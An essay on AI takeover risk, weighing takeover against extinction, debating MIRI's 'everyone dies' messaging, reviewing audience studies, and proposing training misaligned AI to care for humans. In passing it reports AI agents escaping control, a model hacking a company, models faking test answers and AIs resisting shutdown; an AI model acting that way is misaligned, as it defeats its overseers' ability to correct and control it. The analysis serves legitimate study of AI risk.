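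A safeguard against one kind of takeover can make the other more likely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would reduce the value of future civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control. If a future with neither problem is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so the safeguard does more harm than good.

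If the same government would prevent a 20% chance of AI takeover instead, the result depends on *v*. Without the government, the future is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × *v*. The government is worth having if and only if AI rule is less than three quarters as good as free human rule. Someone who puts *v* near zero could justify a very heavy-handed state this way, so it matters whether that estimate is well grounded.

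### Improving futures in which people keep control

Preventing takeover also competes for priority with making a human future better. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, estimates the future's expected value by multiplying "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, by "Flourishing", how good the future would be if we survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. He suggests 80% and 10% as illustrations close to his own views, which gives an expected value of 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

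By the same arithmetic, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating catastrophe. But its priority also depends on whether anyone can do it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is ten to a hundred times as neglected as work on Surviving, and also ten to a hundred times harder to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel. Although they consider Flourishing about a hundred times as large a problem, they claim only that its priority is comparable to that of Surviving, because they are least sure about whether such work can succeed.

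Their model treats the future after a typical AI takeover as nearly worthless, which raises the estimated value of preventing takeovers. If an AI-run future were half as good as a human-run one, preventing all takeovers would gain one percentage point instead of two. They also count a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future in which an AI leaves eight billion people alive but wastes the rest of the universe could therefore count as a failure to survive, while one in which an AI kills everyone and builds a civilisation worth 1% of the best future would not. They partly acknowledge this odd result.

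In the symposium, MacAskill avoids this problem by distinguishing four kinds of work: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has any future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Most work against AI takeover is of the last kind. Its value depends on how much better human-controlled futures would be than AI-controlled ones, so improving the AI-controlled ones makes it less valuable.

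A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, gives a reason to keep the focus on catastrophes. He thinks most potentially permanent changes away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If AI takeover would have this effect, more than 90% of the long-term value would be lost whether or not people survive.

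### Extinction that leaves no AI behind

At the same probability, a pandemic that kills everyone causes twice as many expected deaths as an AI takeover that kills half of humanity. Unlike the takeover, it also leaves no AI civilisation behind, unless AIs could already run one without humans.

Another civilisation might eventually take humanity's place, however. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other animals would evolve intelligence and build a civilisation. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Mogensen is more doubtful. He thinks it plausible that culture that accumulates technology is a rare accident of evolution, in which case human extinction would probably end intelligent life on Earth.

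Suppose another civilisation has a 60% chance of replacing us and would be just as good as ours. A 1% chance of the pandemic then reduces the expected value of the long-term future by 0.4%. A 1% chance of takeover reduces it by more if *v* is below 0.6. If nobody would replace us, a 1% chance of the pandemic reduces it by the full 1%, which is worse than an equally likely takeover whenever the AI civilisation has any positive value.

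A worthless AI civilisation could be worse than no civilisation, because it might occupy space that aliens would have put to good use. So a longtermist who expects the universe to contain many decent aliens should worry more about AI takeover than about pandemics of the same probability. Someone who cares about people alive today should worry more about the pandemics, because a takeover may spare some of those people.

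Such a pandemic may also be very unlikely to end intelligent life for good. In 2025, MacAskill guessed a 1–5% chance that this century the world would pass a point of no return towards the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth. In 2026, he put the chance of an event by 2100 that would stop life from Earth from ever reaching the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of one that would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. He thinks the chance that anyone could predict the effects of the latter is lower.

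### When the far future outweighs everything

The formula is hard to use with the raw number of possible future lives. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> lives is so large that a one-in-10<sup>36</sup> chance of securing them has an expected value of 10<sup>22</sup> lives, over a trillion times the present population. Nothing that happens to people now alive could noticeably change the total. Anyone following the formula would also have to abandon work on preventing takeover for any scheme, however far-fetched, that offered a slightly larger expected number of lives.

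Being unsure about longtermism doesn't solve the problem. Someone who gives it a 1% chance of being true, and simply multiplies the future lives at stake by that chance, still weighs 10<sup>20</sup> lives against 8.2 billion.

One alternative is to measure each loss as a share of the worst possible loss and choose weights that add up to 1. Suppose someone gives half the weight to living people and half to the long-term future, and thinks survivors would live as well as they would have otherwise but a long-term future under AI rule would be worthless. Her expected loss is 20% if a takeover would kill everyone and 11% if it would kill a tenth of people. If she gave living people 90% of the weight, the same change in deaths would cut her expected loss from 20% to 3.8%. The weights reflect her ethical views but don't justify them, and there is no generally accepted way to choose them. Views with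 an upper limit on value avoid the most extreme results, but they imply that beyond some point extra happy lives hardly matter.

The formula also assumes that preventing a takeover secures the human future. Hutchinson suspects that most of what we do now will have no predictable effect after a few centuries, and she used to treat extinction as the clear exception. AI rule could be another exception, since AI systems don't die of old age as dictators do. But a world that has narrowly escaped one takeover may be badly run in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If somebody's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she lives in the badly run world. The future she saved is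 then worth only 1.9% of the best possible one on average, about a fifth of what she would have assumed beforehand.

A large expected loss also doesn't show how much one more researcher or donation can achieve. Vasco Grilo, another of Hutchinson's readers, drew a comparison with a permanent European ban on battery cages for hens. He thinks a little extra campaigning only brings the ban forward by some years, even if the ban then lasts forever. If extra work on AI safety merely postponed a takeover by five years, living people would gain five years of ordinary life, which could be very valuable to them, but a longtermist who thinks AI rule is worthless would count the delay as almost no gain.

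## Whether "everyone dies" is an honest summary

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, announced in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that MIRI would try to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. She expected ordinary bargaining to weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive, because policymakers deal mostly in compromise. MIRI therefore wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". It thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understood this.

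Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She declined, partly because other organisations were already doing this. She wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker version in public. She also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate anything as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. She described MIRI's approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it" and accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to meetings.

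Some of MIRI's allies in AI safety liked its candour and shared its fear of a takeover, and many wanted governments to act. But they questioned whether MIRI had good enough grounds to say that everyone would die, and whether death was its main worry.

### Shulman's charge

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk and the long-term future, had raised both doubts in 2023 in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He was the reader who objected that most people care far more about being killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and many people thought Soares was saying the same. Shulman considered the claim false, and he argued that anyone who agreed with him but made it anyway would be deceiving people who cared little about the distant future in order to make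 them worry more about AI.

Shulman also described how this could happen without anyone lying. Soares cares most about the distant future, and a forecast of universal death motivates people who don't. Someone in his position could gradually adopt the forecast because it is useful, without checking it as carefully as he would an inconvenient one. Shulman compared this to climate change, where activists shouldn't falsely say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans, even though missing it would do real harm.

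Soares denied he had misled anyone. He added a paragraph at the top of his post to make its limited scope clearer, and said he did think it unlikely that people would survive without power. Shulman thanked him for the clarification and said his remaining objections were about the facts, such as whether an AI might keep people alive for trade or science.

That answer addresses the suspicion that Soares was saying something he didn't believe, but it is less convincing on whether he had checked the forecast. By his own account he had given the question little thought, so he may have accepted a convenient forecast without checking it. He also expected people to care more about the distant future on reflection, but a listener can't reflect on it if the warning mentions only her death.

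### How sure a speaker has to be

In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI takeover would kill literally everyone below 50%, though he saw a substantial chance that it would kill at least a billion people. He also doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves believed that everyone would die, since they sometimes mention the possibility that an AI stores human minds and sells them to aliens. Another commenter replied that someone who is 99.99% sure of an event can reasonably say that it "will" happen, as long as they give their honest estimate when the subject comes up.

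Greenblatt accepted this and suggested a much lower threshold. He thought people could honestly say that a misaligned takeover will kill literally everyone if they put the chance of that above 75%. He would even let them count as dead anyone whose brain scan ends up with aliens, as long as they explained this somewhere. But his impression, based partly on talking to Soares in person, was that Yudkowsky and Soares weren't above 75%.

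Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, has a stricter rule for himself. He would not feel comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone if he thought there was a 10% chance of a small human future, for instance on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He considers such futures far less likely than that, and would be surprised if Soares disagreed. He thinks some of his colleagues are considerably less pessimistic, and doesn't expect them to use such confident language.

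Bensinger, who defends MIRI, therefore requires more certainty than Greenblatt, who criticizes it. Someone who gave universal death an 85% chance and a small human future 15% could use the sentence under Greenblatt's rule but not under Bensinger's. Bensinger's rule is better for public warnings, because many listeners will take "will" to mean near certainty. If a weather forecaster says "it will rain" whenever the chance is 80%, listeners can learn from experience that she is wrong one time in five, but they can't learn to interpret forecasts of AI takeover this way.

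The two men mostly agree about what honesty requires, so their dispute is about the evidence. Greenblatt complained that MIRI had centred its message on a catchy claim, then defended it mostly against weak objections and set the better ones aside. He thought that people who say misaligned AI will kill everyone should be ready to answer the best objections, and that reasonable allies would otherwise have to distance themselves from MIRI.

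Duleba's reply didn't help her side much. She wanted to convey a total loss of control, and expected that stories about aliens buying brain scans would reassure nobody. She also found it implausible that an AI would keep humans physically alive, because there would almost certainly be a better way to achieve its aims. Another commenter pointed out that this missed Greenblatt's argument. He was suggesting that an AI might care slightly about people, in which case keeping them alive would be one of its aims. Duleba added that explaining the exotic cases was a poor use of "weirdness points", although her own post had rejected advice to save such points.

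Some readers thought the whole dispute was a distraction. One of them expected newcomers to want to know that extinction was a serious possibility, and didn't think they would lose interest on hearing that an AI might later simulate people as pets. That is probably right, but it is harder to believe that they would stay as interested on hearing that billions of people might survive in their own bodies, an outcome that Greenblatt and Christiano also consider likely.

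### When the speaker's main concern is the distant future

People may distrust even a sincere forecast if the speaker would want the same policy without it. Suppose a man opposes a chemical plant mainly because it would destroy a wetland, and he warns parents that the fumes will kill their children. He may be sincere and right, but the parents can't test the fumes themselves, so they depend on him to tell them if the danger turns out to be smaller. They would want to know about the wetland, because he would oppose the plant even if the fumes were harmless.

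A commenter on MIRI's strategy thought speakers should aim to inform people, and give arguments in which "the stated reasons are the real reasons". A speaker can fail this standard without saying anything false or leaving out anything the audience would be surprised to discover later, if he selects information so that people make the decision he wants.

Bensinger admitted it was somewhat odd for him and his colleagues to make so many arguments about extinction when they care more about whether the cosmic endowment is wasted. He is especially careful with the subject because he thinks it could lead to deceptive messages in the future. If MIRI came to expect that the endowment would be wasted but some humans would survive, he would want it to change its message, even if the new one were less forceful. He feels obliged to mention the endowment in public fairly regularly, though he doesn't always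 include it in a one-minute explanation for a general audience.

He also said that his fear of death was real and that the thought of his family and friends all dying soon distresses him badly, even if, as a philosopher, he thinks losing the long-term future is worse. So for him at least, death is one of the real reasons, and he believes an AI takeover is extremely likely to cause it.

Bensinger's promise is useful because it specifies how MIRI's forecast would have to change before MIRI changed its message. But MIRI would have to notice that its forecast had changed, and it has little practical reason to keep checking, since it would want to stop the development of superintelligence either way. If MIRI regularly published its staff's estimates of how likely humans are to survive a takeover, outsiders could see whether it was keeping the promise. MIRI does sometimes correct a claim when challenged.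 For example, it replaced a paragraph that began "No expert in the world can say" after Bensinger agreed with a reader's criticism of it.

### The title of the 2025 book

Duleba wrote that MIRI was considering a short book for general readers and an online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. The book appeared in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title is a stronger claim than the sentence Greenblatt had objected to, because it drops the word "misaligned". For the title to be true, superintelligence must lead to a takeover and the takeover must kill everyone.

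The probability of the title's claim is therefore the probability of an AI takeover, once someone builds superintelligence, multiplied by the probability that the takeover kills everyone. If both are 95%, the result is about 90%. With Greenblatt's later estimate of 25% for extinction after a takeover, the result drops to about 24%, and even certainty that AI will take over would raise it only to 25%. If the two probabilities are equal, each has to be at least about 87% for the result to reach 75%.

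A MIRI employee, giving his own views in another LessWrong discussion, argued that the slogan could be true even if alignment isn't difficult. Companies would only have to build superintelligence before solving alignment, and he thought this very likely given how little they spend on the problem. Another commenter replied that the slogan would be false if alignment happened by default, and the employee agreed and corrected his comment. The slogan is thus partly a prediction about how companies will behave, though readers can't tell this from its wording.

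Bensinger defended the book's stark title by arguing that it made the endorsements more powerful. He thought readers would be shocked to see respected people recommend a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but would be less interested if it were called *The AI Crucible*. This is a good reason for people who believe a stark title to keep it, but it isn't evidence that the title is true.

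In a review posted on X, MacAskill called the risk of misaligned takeover "enormously important", but objected that the book skips over the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thinks people could use huge amounts of AI labour during that period to help align the next generation of systems. This is an argument against being nearly certain that AI will take over. He has said elsewhere that humans would probably survive disempowerment, so he has reasons to reject both halves of the title.

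Shlegeris defended the review in a conversation that Bensinger later published. He said the book's central claim is that superintelligence, on current trends, is overwhelmingly likely to lead to misaligned AIs that kill everyone. He and MacAskill disagree with this claim, and he thought the book failed to justify it. In his view, much weaker claims would be enough for most decisions, but the book did not emphasise them, so it was fair for MacAskill to respond to the stronger one.

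Bensinger agreed that this was fair, but thought critics who share most of MIRI's practical conclusions should say so, especially to such a large audience. He understood from Shlegeris that MacAskill probably agreed that AI companies were behaving irresponsibly and that governments might need to slow them down. He said agreement on points like these mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. His complaint about the review is reasonable, but it also suggests that the book didn't need to rest its case on near certainty, since a 20–50% chance of disaster would support most of what MIRI wants.

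Mild language caused trouble too. In his first post responding to the review, Bensinger took MacAskill to favour advancing AI as fast as possible. After another reader objected, he added a note apologising if he had misunderstood. He told Shlegeris that "enormously important" had sounded as if it might be a polite way of describing a 1-in-10,000 risk. If someone who works on AI risk could read the phrase that way, members of the public could too. This supports Duleba's complaint about watered-down messages, although a number would have prevented the misunderstanding without a starker phrase.

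### Three separate complaints

These arguments combine the complaints that "everyone dies" is false, that it is overconfident, and that it isn't the speaker's real reason for concern. The evidence is different for each.

Nobody can currently show that "everyone dies" is false. It would be false if an AI takeover left many people alive, but whether one would depends on the motives of AI systems that don't yet exist. There is also no good evidence that MIRI's leaders are lying. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, someone from MIRI wrote that its staff wouldn't be comfortable with "AI is going to kill everyone" if they thought AI was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. The same person gave about even odds that an AI wouldn't keep any human brain scans in the long term. Greenblatt's evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the claim consists mostly of their remarks about stored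 minds, but they could make such remarks while expecting every human body to be destroyed, which most people would probably call dying.

The charge of overconfidence is much stronger. Greenblatt and Christiano have worked on AI risk for years and expect many people to survive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He calls the death of literally everyone very plausible, but not the most likely outcome.

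A more sceptical commenter on MIRI's post, very probably Barnett, put the chance of doom this century below 20%, compared with more than 80% for several people at MIRI. He complained that MIRI's theories make no new predictions that anyone could test before the disaster. MIRI's defenders replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as we know Stockfish will beat a human at chess even though we can't predict its moves. The sceptic answered that even if AI development had a predictable endpoint, MIRI would need more evidence to show that everyone dies.

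The chess example illustrates his point. A beginner who plays Stockfish is sure to lose, but nobody can predict how many of his pieces will still be on the board when he does. Similarly, a person could be sure that superintelligence would defeat humanity but very unsure how many people would be left alive. Kokotajlo objected to calling MIRI's view unfalsifiable, because if two theories make the same predictions until the end, neither is more testable than the other. The objection is fair, and it also applies to forecasts of survival, which gives both sides a reason to be less confident.

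The MIRI employee who defended the slogan also argued that it would be dishonest for MIRI to say "we're really not sure" when its leaders are sure. That's true of the leaders' own opinion, but they can also say that other people who greatly fear a takeover expect many humans to survive one. Otherwise, listeners can easily get a false idea of what researchers think. One reader of the 2023 thread had thought that everyone dying was considered by far the most likely result of unaligned AI, probably more than 90% of the possible outcomes. He was surprised to learn from the comments that many people disagreed.

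The complaint about real reasons is partly justified. Bensinger plainly fears the deaths themselves, and MIRI doesn't hide its other concern. It says in a footnote to its strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and would waste a great deal of potential, and the book's online supplement also discusses the wider loss. But people who know only the book's title or a one-minute explanation won't have read either.

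Soares's own advice is a good reason to say more than "everyone dies". *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people to say what they actually believe about the danger, loudly and often. Soares later explained to Bensinger that he wanted people to say plainly, at least once, what they think the important problem is, not to be rude. That advice also applies to a speaker whose greatest worry is losing the long-term future. He could say that he expects everyone to die, and that he would still oppose building superintelligence if he expected people to survive but be left powerless. A listener who cares mainly about her family would then know to ask how sure he is that everyone will die.

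## How audiences respond to warnings of extinction and of lost control

A speaker who expects many people to survive a takeover can't honestly say that everyone will die, but he still needs words for an outcome he considers about as bad. People who worry about AI have argued over which words to use. One of them thought an AI might have reasons other than kindness to spare people, doubted that anyone could explain those reasons to the public, and wanted a phrase that conveyed the danger anyway. The discussion produced four candidates, each with an obvious weakness:

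- "AIs kill a large share of humanity, including children." This keeps the threat of death but is clumsy. Listeners can't tell whether "a large share" means a tenth of humanity or nearly everyone, or who would rule the survivors.
- "AIs totally disempower humanity." Many people already feel powerless, and may answer that capitalism or society disempowered them long ago.
- "AIs overthrow the US government." Officials who work on national security would grasp this at once, but it makes the danger sound smaller than it is.
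- "AI causes a national security emergency." This could just as well describe a military conflict with China.

Another participant weakly preferred the last two for American policymakers. He thought policymakers see little difference between a national security crisis and the death of everyone, and care much less than AI safety researchers do about whether 99% or 100% of people die. A speaker using either one would have to explain how AI systems could take over. But he thought "kills literally everyone" needs the same explanation, because it leaves out that AI systems with their own goals would cause the deaths.

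### What joint statements say

Drafters of a joint statement also need wording that every signatory will accept. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement's main clause as a prominent example of such warnings: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who thinks extinction after a takeover is 25% likely can agree with it as easily as someone who thinks it nearly certain. It doesn't cover outcomes in which humanity survives but loses power.

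The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The possible harms appear only in an introductory paragraph, which starts with economic obsolescence and disempowerment and ends with extinction. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists them in the same order. Because "disempowerment" appears next to "economic obsolescence", readers may take it to mean losing their jobs rather than losing any say over the future.

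The signatories agree on a policy rather than a forecast, so people with very different fears can sign, which may help explain who did. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter lists religious leaders, political figures from left and right, and five Nobel laureates, and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warn that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but the letter mentions neither extinction nor disempowerment. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

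Soares thought this played down the danger. He objected, for example, to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of AI models that sometimes break out of secure test environments and hack companies, while signatories would mean AI systems that build their own factories until they crush humanity.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it. Because the drafters didn't spell out the full danger, people could sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Mowshowitz thinks a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer or less prominent signatories. Some signatories were blunter in their own comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

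Signature counts don't show which wording persuades people best, because each statement's organisers approached different people and wanted different things from them. "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared shortly after the news that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that news may have persuaded more people than the wording did.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

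Some critics object to public talk of extinction, however carefully worded, because they think it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it does in 2024, in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

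Hoes and Gilardi found that the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first experiment and 0.25 in their third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

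*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. The effect on institutions is harder to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still shift funding, expertise or regulators' attention, even if it doesn't change what individual readers worry about.

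So a speaker has little reason to avoid the word "extinction" for fear that listeners will stop caring about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi define the existential narrative as one in which AI escapes human control and catastrophe may follow, so their results can't show whether readers responded to the loss of control or to the catastrophe. The change was also small, at a quarter of a point, and it was measured straight after reading, so it might not last.

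### What moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk about topics other than existential risk. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups of the population.

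The paper does not name a funder. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want strong regulation of AI, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings of extinction look weak.

The study's description of existential risk messages as "ineffective" is too strong. Its method only compares messages with one another, so one theme would come last even if every message moved people to act. Three messages are also very few to judge a theme by. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. A badly worded message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

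Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of their own death, so most people may notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but then dismiss it. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. In another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, fearful warnings about existential risk from AI raised people's sense of the risk more than hopeful ones did. Both kinds made people more likely to look for information and discuss the subject, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid it. The hopeful appeal increased support for regulation the most, partly because it persuaded people that regulation would work, while the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

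Trippenbach and colleagues' theory doesn't predict whether a warning about losing control would work better than one about extinction. If people do avoid thinking about death, the warning about losing control might work better. But the researchers also think people struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own experience, and living under AI rule is at least as unfamiliar as dying.

They discuss one apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war. They argue that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many people remembered bombed cities. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but since July 2026, AI agents have broken out of a company's control in at least one widely reported case. So a message test from October 2025 can't show how people would respond to a warning about lost control now.

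*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence. Respondents rated reasons for not developing advanced AI, and the best-supported reasons concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute reports these reasons as a group, so the result doesn't show whether extinction had more support than enfeeblement.

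The two findings are compatible. Someone can consider extinction the best reason not to build superhuman AI, yet think it unlikely and be more willing to sign a petition about jobs. Respondents in the institute's poll were also judging advanced AI specifically, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared future dangers with harms people can see today.

### Which danger people believe

People seem to find loss of control easier to believe than extinction. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, more Americans thought AI was likely to escape human control than thought it was likely to destroy humanity.

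Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* provides similar evidence. After finding that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, the research organisation looked at why others disagreed. About 23% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while only about 9% said AI would stay under human control. The comparison is rough because the statement mentions extinction but not control, which gave respondents more reason to dispute extinction. But some who rejected extinction accepted that AI might pose other risks, so a warning about control might have persuaded them.

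People can agree with a warning about extinction from AI without expecting AI to kill them. In an older Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

Some evidence also bears on the objection that people who feel powerless will hear no threat in "disempowerment". In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 74% of American adults were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% that it could end the human race. In surveys and focus groups across five countries, the Seismic Foundation found that people saw technological change as something that happens to them, and that this added to their sense of grievance. One American participant complained about rich people and "tech bros" who just see dollar signs.

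People who feel powerless may care a good deal about losing more power. The greater danger may be that they misunderstand who would take it. If they hear "disempowerment" as a complaint about billionaires, they may support measures that target powerful companies but do little to prevent AI systems from taking over by themselves.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which national security professionals, including former senior US officials and retired military commanders, answered separate questions about control and death. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to conduct it. A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years. 40% saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 in which AI kills at least ten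 million people.

These figures don't show how many respondents expect people to survive a loss of control. The first counts people who expect an event, the second counts people who give one at least a small chance, and the deadlines differ. Ten million deaths is also far from extinction, at about one person in 800. But the first figure does show that many people in this field take a permanent loss of control seriously when the question doesn't mention extinction. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, and its lead author is sure they would have influenced the results.

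The same survey supports the objection to the phrase "a national security emergency". When respondents ranked the threats AI poses to the United States, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. An official who hears the phrase without explanation will probably think of a hostile country armed with AI, and might conclude that the United States should build more powerful AI faster.

### A direct comparison

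None of these studies randomly assigned people to read either that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive without power. Hoes and Gilardi combined the two ideas, Trippenbach and colleagues had no separate theme for lost control, and the polls measured opinions rather than the effect of a message. Campaigners are therefore guessing when they say that "everyone dies" works best or that it puts people off.

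Researchers could fairly easily test how people respond to these warnings. Every participant would read the same account of an AI takeover, from the same source and with the same stated probability, but with one of three endings: everyone dies, half of humanity dies, or everyone lives comfortably but never again has a say over the future. Participants would then say how believable and how bad the outcome was, and choose whether to sign a real petition. They should also describe in their own words what would happen to people like them, because some might read the third ending as mass unemployment.

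The experiment would have to be large, because two warnings will probably differ less in their effects than a warning and no warning. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the difference between a warning and no warning was about a quarter of a point. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point.

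A few weeks later, a follow-up could tell the people who read the extinction warning that some researchers who fear an AI takeover expect many people to survive it. If their trust in the source and their support for action hardly changed, that would be some evidence that the readers who expected newcomers to stay interested were right. If both fell sharply, the support gained through the starker warning would have depended on people not knowing that researchers disagree.

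## Proposals for improving how people are treated after a takeover

Some researchers want to make it more likely that people would survive an AI takeover and live tolerably afterwards. They think misaligned AIs could still differ in how caring, spiteful or open to bargaining they are.

Survival alone might not be worth much. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research notes that an AI with an extremely weak motive to spare humanity could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. Leaving Earth habitable would take more of the AI's resources. How people are treated therefore depends on how much the AI cares and what it cares about.

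### Concern for people as a fallback

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), asks what kind of misaligned AI people should prefer if they can't stop one from taking power. He would like it to care enough about humans to give them a small utopia, even if it used most of the universe for its own ends. He would also like it to want people to do well by their own standards, not by the AI's.

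Even if alignment fails, developers might still be able to give an AI some of the traits they want, because some traits may be easier to train than others. Developers would like AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down, but this may be unnatural for a capable AI because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal it had. A training method that couldn't make an AI corrigible might still make it slightly concerned about people. Finnveden therefore wants researchers to study how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's "personality", and to choose the ones that produce the traits they prefer.

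The simplest method is to reward a model for treating people well in tests. But its concern for people would have to last after humans lost control of it, and developers can't easily recreate that situation. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model in small steps, might change its behaviour only in the cases developers can test. Finnveden thinks a trait is more likely to carry over to other situations if it appears without much targeted adjustment, for example after a change in the original training data. As a last resort, a company could train several models under different conditions, test them all for concern about people and deploy the best. He calls this a hail-mary effort, partly because the models might recognise the tests and fake the right answers.

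To test part of the idea, researchers could train concern for people into two groups of models, then train the first group further on difficult tasks where that concern hurts performance and the second on tasks where it doesn't. The researchers would then observe how the models behave when they appear to have escaped supervision. Christiano expects further training to remove kindness only if kindness makes an AI do worse, so he should expect the first group to lose more of it. If the concern vanished in both groups, the case for a fallback would be much weaker. Even if it lasted, a far more capable AI might lose it.

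Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts", which would be stronger than slight concern (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, so he thinks people will fail if they try to dominate it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He thinks most AI mothers would keep the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

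That is a reasonable account of why an AI might preserve such an instinct, but not of how anyone could instill it. The same reasoning would lead an AI to preserve a slightly wrong version of it. Mothers also normally raise children to become independent, whereas an AI that looked after humanity as a baby forever would keep people safe but disempowered.

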